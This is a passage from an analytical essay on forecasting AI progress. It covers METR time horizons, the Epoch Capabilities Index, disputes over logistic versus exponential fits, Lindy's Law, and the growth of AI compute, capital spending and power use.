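The measurements are weakest at the top of the scale. To place a system, METR needs some tasks that the system solves and some that it fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In 2025 the leading systems had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the tasks that took one to two hours but none of those that took two to four, which gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of the longer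 tasks it failed were cybersecurity contests. A company could noticeably raise a system's horizon, even unintentionally, by training it for a handful of such problems.

Lee gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which spans more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, had a measured time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite used.

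METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

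### A straight line for the same progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that a system's result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates both from the results. The zero point is arbitrary because Epoch could add 1,000 to every capability and difficulty estimate without changing the differences between them.

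| System | Released | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon rose 45-fold and the ECI rose by 24 points. The ECI's zero is arbitrary, so the 24-point rise does not mean that capability increased by 19 percent. The leading ECI score has risen nearly linearly since the spring of 2024, by about 15 points a year, and had reached 167 by September 2026.

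A rule of thumb that the technology writer Ramez Naam mentions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reconciles the chart that seems to show explosive growth with the one that seems to show steady progress. Among the systems METR measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. Fifteen points a year is then three doublings a year, or one every four months, which is also METR's recent pace. The ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, much like the index in the invented example.

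The claim that "AI progress is exponential" is therefore incomplete without a unit. A forecast of something observable, however, doesn't depend on which chart the forecaster uses. The four doublings in the earlier example of the working week correspond to 20 ECI points, and by this rule of thumb the wait is 16 months on both charts. The only disagreement is over whether to call those 16 months explosive, which neither chart can resolve.

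Log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, gives a third shape. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity after their first stage of training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, followed by a large improvement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon of OpenAI's systems rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, but much of that gain came from later training, which these perplexity figures leave out. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is a measurement artifact.

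### Are all doublings equally hard?

On METR's chart, a step from 3 to 30 minutes is as high as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the steps are equally hard for AI. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their test-takers were 26 AI systems, and the questions were METR's 228 tasks. They then compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people.

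Over most of the range of METR's suite, a task's difficulty for AI systems rises by a similar amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's models, which allow for this flat stretch, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method did on all 12 measures they tried. Predictions improved mostly for GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

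This weakens a claim such as "AI improved as much in 2023 as in 2025" when the evidence is the number of doublings. It weakens the case for the long-run trend much less. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each system's ability without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's points almost exactly. They suggest that METR's chart may have been measuring this ability.

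Their warning about longer tasks matters more for forecasts. The longest tasks in the data they used take people about 30 hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that, flattens again or rises more steeply. If two-week tasks are hardly harder for AI than one-week tasks, the doubling from one week to two will come quickly. If long projects require some ability that short ones don't, that doubling could take years, even with AI systems improving at the same pace as before.

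### Lewis's objection and the case for hours

Gregory Lewis doubts that any vertical axis for general capability is sound. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, he points out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75 percent of METR's tasks, GPT-5 solved 70 percent and o3 solved 66 percent. Converted to time horizons, Opus 4.5 scores about twice as high as GPT-5 and three times as high as o3. A chart of the raw percentages would favor the view that progress has been disappointing. Lewis accepts that METR established the conversion by careful measurement, but he doubts we would call Alice, who solves 75 percent of the tasks, three times as good a software engineer as Bob, who solves 65 percent. He also suspects that many benchmarks would show exponential progress if someone timed people on them, so the technique may produce exponential curves too easily.

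Lee gives a horizon of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came two months later. If hours measured capability itself, those two months would have added as much capability as the entire earlier history of AI, which is a similarly odd result.

I think Lewis is right about capability in the terms of his own example, because nobody has found a scale on which "twice as capable" has a definite meaning.

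Time has a true zero and equal units, so it is clear what it means for the length of the tasks that AI completes to double. It is also familiar outside AI research, where employers plan projects and pay wages by the hour. A forecaster can use METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will manage a week of programming work, without having to decide whether the system that does it will be 2 or 20 times as capable as today's.

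METR's curve meets the first half of the measurement premise, since the plotted quantity has grown exponentially in a meaningful unit. The evidence is weaker for the second half, which requires the quantity to track something that matters. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark built from paid programming jobs, a job's price should reflect the hours it takes, but price had no correlation with whether AI succeeded. Kwa reports this in a January 2026 note for METR and says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

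### From the test to the workplace

A system that fails half the time is of limited use when each failure has serious consequences. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the 80 percent curve is lower but still exponential. This is partly a result of the method, because if β is the same for every system, the 80 percent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 percent horizon and the two must grow at the same rate. Kwa warns that METR's horizons for different success rates are not fully independent estimates. Some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more, and he thinks measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

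The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of the differences. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This overstates the case, since rapid progress on well-defined programming tasks is at least some evidence about well-defined programming work. But METR's November update supports his concern about judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that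 METR included a similar caveat in its assessment of Anthropic that month, noting that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement.

Kwa's note lists further conclusions that people wrongly draw from the chart:

- A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the AI works alone for four hours. It refers to the human labour the AI can replace, and the AI usually finishes much faster.
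- It doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than four hours.
- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates. Even if the AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures may take people longer to fix.
- Horizons in one field don't carry over to another. They are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and Kwa puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
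- A horizon of several months has no clear meaning yet, because people usually do projects of that length together and METR's tasks involve no collaboration.

He still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months for software and research tasks, and considers it more important than any particular system's horizon.

Data from inside AI companies now allow a rough comparison between test results and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the agents still failed more than half of the shorter tasks, though METR's test had already put the best systems' time horizon at 16 hours or more. Success rates also ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training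 runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam estimates that AI reaches 80 percent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into METR horizons give values 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the gap were constant, a forecaster could allow for it by adding a fixed delay, which for a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace.

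OpenAI's figures at lower success rates fit the trend better. In October the agents succeeded on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had succeeded on 23 percent of tasks half as long. At these success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's long-run rate if the mix of tasks stayed similar. Real progress may therefore be close to the benchmark's pace when people can easily check the result and try again, but Naam's slower curve is the better guide when a failed attempt has serious consequences.

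## Predicting when a growth trend will bend

The persistence premise is that growth will continue long enough to reach the level that matters. The easiest way to test it is to look for a bend in the existing data. In 2026, several researchers tried this with METR's time horizons and disagreed about the result despite using nearly the same numbers.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling K is lower than the matching exponential by a fraction of exactly x/K, where x is the curve's current height. At 2 percent of the ceiling it is 2 percent lower, and at the inflection point it is half as high. This gap is the only evidence in the curve about where the ceiling is.

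METR's measurement errors are large enough to hide a bend in the trend. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and noted that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. A logistic curve is also a factor of two below the exponential it first followed when it reaches its inflection point, so one measurement can't show whether growth has already passed its fastest point. Showing that would require a series of low results, which may take a year or more to collect.

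Even with good data, the ceiling is the least certain part of a logistic fit. Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year and gets 10, then 20, then just below 40. Exactly one logistic curve passes through these three points.

| Third measurement | Ceiling of the curve | Years from then to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 38 | 200 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 400 | 3.1 |
| 39.5 | 800 | 4.2 |
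| 40 | none | never |

A 5 percent error in the third measurement can make growth with no ceiling appear to have a ceiling of 200. If the third measurement is 41, the same equation describes growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The date of the inflection point varies less than the ceiling, because a ceiling eight times as high delays it by only about three and a half years.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data. Small differences in the early part of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings), and METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing. An exponential fits the data very well on a logarithmic scale, but it would also fit the first eight hours of growth for the bacteria in the dish, so a good fit doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

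### Four curves with the same past

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did, to fit four shapes to METR's results. The systems' ability could rise over time in a straight line, along one of two accelerating curves, or towards a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four shapes fit the existing data about equally well. The table gives his average estimates of when AI will complete half of the tasks that take a person one month or 125 years.

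| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling predict dates for month-long tasks that differ by less than a year. Whether a ceiling exists matters far more, and the data provide almost no evidence about that. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the doomsday equation. His estimate of that date stayed at his starting assumption, so the data contained no information about it.

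His power law could have shown growth slower or faster than exponential, and it came out faster. So the record up to early 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown, although it did not rule out a ceiling at a higher level.

### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the best-known case for a bend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that METR had classed as leading at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint, whereas METR had said that a logistic fit put it far in the future. The mean squared error was 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, equivalent to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

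Much of the S-curve's apparent advantage comes from measuring the errors in minutes. If a curve is 20 percent too low everywhere, it misses GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes on METR's original suite by about 1 minute, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 35. After squaring, the newer system's error counts a thousand times as much. If the S-curve had put GPT-4's horizon at zero, the mean squared error would have risen by only about 2. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of systems from 2025, and six years of earlier growth hardly affect it. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 20 percent error counts the same for every system, but Ge and colleagues scored it in minutes.

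Ge and colleagues' own results show how much the fitting method matters. They also tried a model built from exponential parts, which can come arbitrarily close to METR's curve if one part shrinks to almost nothing. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. Since the model could have taken nearly the same shape, the difference must come from what each fit was set up to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors is unfair. Their S-curve also has three adjustable numbers where the exponential has two, and they scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

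Their second model treats a system's time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from reasoning, which means working through a problem in steps before answering. Each ability follows its own S-curve. A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time, as the airspeed record did through successive generations of engines. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with evenly spaced inflection points. Early on, every factor grows and their growth rates add up. Each time a factor matures, the total growth rate drops, and after the last one matures, the product levels off.

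In the fitted model, basic ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The levelling-off was an assumption, though, because the model includes only these two technologies. As the paper puts it, "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau". Anyone who extends METR's trend in effect assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at the usual rate. A forecaster can't tell from data on past systems which assumption is right.

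Ge and colleagues wrote that their aim was to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps this disclaimer but has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### What the next systems showed

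On METR's original suite, o3 scored 94 minutes and Grok 4 scored 109. o3 came out seven weeks before 6 June 2025, and Grok 4 came out a month after that date. The fitted S-curve reached half its ceiling between the two releases, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes.

In December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite. The lower end of its confidence interval is well below 200 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve, but later results did. METR had by then moved to its larger suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, so a fair conversion might lift the curve's ceiling to about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by May. Refitting the S-curve that month would have meant more than tripling its ceiling after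 three months.

The second model did little better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, then flattened. But that trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, reaches only about five hours by July 2026, and AI systems had passed that level months earlier. METR's trend was therefore too low as well. Growth had sped up, although Ge and colleagues had suggested it would slow down.

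A better way to compare curves is to score them on data left out of the fit, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did for four measures of AI ability. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, scored their predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, had sped up since 2023. Two separate trends gave the best description, with systems trained to reason improving two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test could not have identified an S-curve.

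### Bends that forecasters expected too early

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026. He agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he complains that forecasters tend to put the bend at the time of their forecast. He gives two earlier examples.

Solar power is one example. A chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra compares actual installations with the projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. According to Alexander, the agency projected in each edition that the amount of new solar power added per year would level off or fall slightly, but it kept growing. The agency presents these figures as scenarios that depend on government policy, so part of the gap may reflect policies that came later.

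The other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that the fall would slow, but rates kept dropping at much the same pace. Alexander thinks the fall may have ended last year in South Korea, while it continues in Colombia and Chile.

A long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence of bias than a single miss, which could be bad luck. Unbiased forecasters should be too high about as often as too low. Both organisations employed specialists who knew the subject well, but they still expected a bend year after year.

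An older case shows that even excellent data may not help. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States, using the 13 censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve had an inflection point in 1914 and a ceiling of about 197 million. It did well for thirty years, predicting 122 million people for 1930 and 149 million for 1950, when the censuses counted 123 million and 151 million. But by 1960 it was 20 million too low, predicting 159 million when the census counted 179 million. The population passed the predicted ceiling before the end of the 1960s and is now more than 340 million.

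Pearl and Reed had 120 years of data, far more accurate than METR's, and growth was already slowing when they wrote. Their ceiling for the US population was still too low by more than 140 million, because it reflected the birth rates and immigration of their own period, and both changed after the Second World War.

Alexander picked these cases to illustrate the mistake of predicting a bend too early, so they don't show how often people make it. Someone with the opposite aim could list Malthus's population forecast, the doomsday equation and the airspeed record, where extending the curve gave the wrong answer. Such lists can warn against either mistake, but they don't show which is more common.

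### A rule for trends nobody understands

Alexander agrees that the best way to predict a bend is to understand what drives the trend. When the drivers are completely unknown, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.

The rule comes from an assumption about timing. Suppose a trend will last L years in total and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The share of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if L is less than T + x, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + x). The probability of this is

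P(ends within x years) = 1 − T/(T + x) = x/(T + x)

Setting x equal to T gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The average remaining life is infinite, because the formula leaves some chance of an extremely long life.

Alexander dates the rapid improvement of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. He argues that anyone who says it will stop sooner than this should have a model of AI progress that explains why.

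The result depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI and METR both found faster growth from 2024, when the first reasoning systems appeared. If a new trend started then, it was about two years old when Alexander wrote, and its chance of ending within the next two years was 2/(2 + 2), or 50 percent. If the trend started in 2017, a date he also mentions, the chance was 18 percent.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
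|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

These figures are consistent because they apply to different trends. If the doubling time goes back from four months to seven, the trend that began in 2024 has ended, but the one that began in 2019 continues. A forecaster whose target date depends on the faster pace should use the younger trend and the higher risk. For a forecaster who needs only continued growth at the older rate, 22 percent is closer. Readers can't tell which risk applies if a forecaster quotes the rule without naming the trend.

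The rule also gives only the chance that a trend will change, not the direction of the change. In 2024, the trend accelerated. Part of the 22 percent should therefore cover the possibility that AI improves faster than the trend and reaches the target sooner.

The rule's main weakness is that it assumes complete ignorance. The doomsday equation of 1960 fitted about 1,960 years of population data. The rule gives a 0.15 percent chance that the acceleration in that record would end within three years, but the growth rate peaked in 1963. A demographer who understood the fall in death rates had good reason to put the chance much higher. Researchers know less about what makes AI systems improve, but they know a good deal about the spending, chips and electricity involved, so the rule is at best a starting point for AI.

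### The trillion-pound baby

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that people who extend AI curves commit the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody concludes that it will keep doubling until it leaves for college. Marcus wrote the post in May 2026, after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. He was criticizing extrapolations of the time horizon and a forecast that the AI company Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

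A 7.5-pound baby that doubled in weight every four months would reach a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. This projection is obviously absurd because people have watched many babies grow up and know roughly when their growth slows and how much adults weigh. Nobody has seen an AI trend run its full course, so there is no similar record to show when its growth will slow or where it will level off.

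Marcus mentions a joke that the time horizon will one day be 580 times the age of the universe, and says we can be sure it won't. Getting there from 16 hours would take 52 more doublings, while reaching a working month of about 170 hours would take only 3.4. The analogy is a very good argument that the trend will end before 52 more doublings, but hardly bears on whether it will last for 3.4. Many of the forecasts that matter for the economy, though, need somewhere between three and ten more doublings.

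Marcus also gives reasons why AI might slow down. Energy or chips could run short, and companies may run out of gains from tuning systems to resemble the tests. He also thinks much recent progress comes from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which work best in programming and mathematics and may help less with problems that have no checkable answer. Unlike the example of the baby, these reasons concern what drives AI's growth, so they could support a forecast that the curve will bend. But a forecast would need dates or quantities, which Marcus doesn't give.

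### The record of many technologies

Selected examples can support either side, so it is better to measure how well simple extrapolation worked across a large set of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with historical data on 53 technologies whose costs had tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost, so the effects of past shocks carry forward.

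Two kinds of error then build up in a forecast. New shocks accumulate each year, and the forecaster has also estimated the drift imperfectly from a limited record. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock and the record covers m years, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is, for independent shocks, about

s · √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the square root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the drift, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast covers more years than the historical record. In Farmer and Lafond's full version, part of each shock also carries over to the next year.

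They tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. After rescaling, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. If large and lasting bends had been common, the errors should have been bigger than the formula allows. Extending the trend was therefore a reasonable default for these technologies, provided the forecaster widened the margin of error for each further year ahead.

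If an AI time horizon doubles three times a year, with yearly shocks of one doubling (a figure invented for illustration), a five-year forecast based on a seven-year record has a typical error of 2.9 doublings, or a factor of about 7. With a two-year record, the typical error is 4.2 doublings, or a factor of about 18. The errors look much smaller when measured in time: at three doublings a year, they amount to about 12 and 17 months.

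There are two reasons to expect larger errors for AI. People are more likely to have kept decades of cost data for technologies that succeeded, so early failures are probably missing from the 53 technologies. AI time horizons have also been growing about eightfold a year, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years under Moore's Law. Growth that far outside ordinary experience may be harder to sustain, and the historical data provide little evidence about it.

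Later research examined whether forecasts improve when they are based on production instead of time. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. In that comparison, a logarithmic measure of the error grew in proportion to how far ahead the forecast was, typically by 2.5 percent a year. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

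This is probably because production often grows exponentially. A fixed improvement per doubling of production is then also a fixed improvement per year, so the two laws predict nearly the same thing. The same applies to forecasts of AI progress based on computing power instead of dates. As long as computing power grows at a steady rate, such a forecast will agree with METR's trend and add little independent support. If that rate changes, the two will diverge, and the forecast based on computing power might show the bend before it appears in the time horizons.

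## The money, power, chips and research effort that keep AI growth going

It is easier to investigate how long growth in computing power can continue than how long growth in time horizons can, because someone has to buy, house and power every AI chip. A steady trend in results may depend on exponentially growing inputs, in which case it lasts only as long as people can keep multiplying those inputs.

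### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Moore's law is the best-known case. The magazine Asterisk puts the growth in chip density at 35 percent a year for half a century. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research this took. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

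Doubling chip density came to require more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Since the growth rate of chip density hardly changed, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

An 18-fold rise in research effort over a little more than four decades is about 7 percent a year, or one doubling every ten years. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, uses a factor of 25, presumably from an earlier draft. That would shorten the doubling time by only about a year.

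The same comment objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one had. Needing 25 times as many researchers for that looks like a small increase by comparison. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also cites a study by Fort and coauthors of more than four decades of company records, which found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per research dollar than before. Both are reasonable objections to a general claim that ideas are running out. They matter less for Moore's law as a forecast, because the industry still needed 18 times the research effort to keep up the pace of doubling.

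AI developers have to multiply their inputs much faster than chipmakers did to sustain Moore's law. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. At that rate it doubles four times in about 21 months, whereas the research effort behind Moore's law took about 40 years to double four times. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work the blog Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

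### How fast the inputs grow

The electricity figures below are for 2025 and come from two International Energy Agency (IEA) publications, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The figure for capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) compares company plans for 2026 with 2025. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates of recent trends.

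| Input | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× |
| Computing capacity of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× |
| Power drawn by the largest training runs | 2.2× |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 1.8× |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 1.5× |
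| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.5× |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 1.17× |
| Electricity used worldwide | 1.03× |

These rates are fairly consistent with each other. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. Together, these rates imply that training compute (computing power) grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured 5-fold. By the same calculation, capital spending that grows about 1.7-fold a year would buy 2.5 times as much new computing capacity each year.

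Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. Longer training runs have also contributed. Their length has grown about 1.4× a year, but Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. If nothing else changed, compute growth would drop from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once or by spreading a run across several data centres.

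Training compute at the leading companies has also grown faster than the world's supply of chips, which can continue only while those companies take a growing share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80 percent within five years, after which their compute can't grow faster than the total.

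### Seven trillion dollars and sixteen gigawatts

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had $410 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. By April 2026 they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, as Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* reported. The ratio is 1.77, an increase of 77 percent. Four more years at that rate give

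725 × 1.77⁴ ≈ $7,100 billion in 2030

For comparison, US GDP in the table starts at roughly $33 trillion, based on Epoch AI's remark that $1 trillion is about 3 percent of it, and grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation. The last column starts from the power of the largest AI data centre in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the power of the site's computers at about 1,037 megawatts, somewhat more than the average demand of the city of San Diego.

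| Year | Spending, growing 77% a year | Share of US GDP | Largest site, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% | 1.0 GW |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% | 2.1 GW |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% | 4.1 GW |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 10% | 8.3 GW |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18% | 16.6 GW |

In 2030 the four companies would spend about the same share of US GDP that all American firms and households now invest in buildings, equipment, software and homes. By 2034 they would spend more than the whole US GDP. So the growth rate has to fall before then, unless the economy starts growing many times faster than it does now. This limit gives little indication of whether growth will slow as early as 2027 or 2028.

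The calculation is also very sensitive to the growth rate, which comes from a single pair of years. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026) thinks combined spending of $1 trillion in 2027 is likely. That would be about 37 percent more than the $720–740 billion that the four companies, as of October, expected to spend in 2026. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach $2.6 trillion in 2030, or 6 percent of GDP.

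The dollar total also doesn't translate directly into AI capacity. Business Standard attributes part of Meta's increase to more expensive components, and some of Amazon's spending goes to other parts of its business. But a total for four companies also leaves out newcomers. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

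If the largest site's power demand doubles every year, it will reach 16.6 gigawatts in 2030. Running at that level all year would use 145 terawatt-hours, less than half a percent of the world's electricity but about 15 percent of what the IEA expects all data centres to use that year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, so yearly doubling gives a figure just above the top of that range. By about 2039, the site would need more electricity than the whole world uses. Long before then, its owner would have to find a place where a grid or a set of power plants could supply it. A company can also divide a training run among several sites, so the largest site's power demand could level off while total computing power keeps growing.

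For the next two years, construction plans are better evidence than either curve, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The capacity of the largest site rose from about 100,000 in mid-2024 to 1.5 million at xAI's Colossus 2. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI fitted a trend of 3.3 times a year to ten observations, and continuing that trend would require about 6 million by then. Unless someone opens a larger site first, growth in the largest site's capacity will have slowed to roughly 2.2 times a year.

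### Chips and memory

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, but far more slowly than in 2023, when the computing capacity of new chips grew about sixfold in a year. The component in shortest supply in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Samsung, which makes the memory and profits from high prices, expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*.

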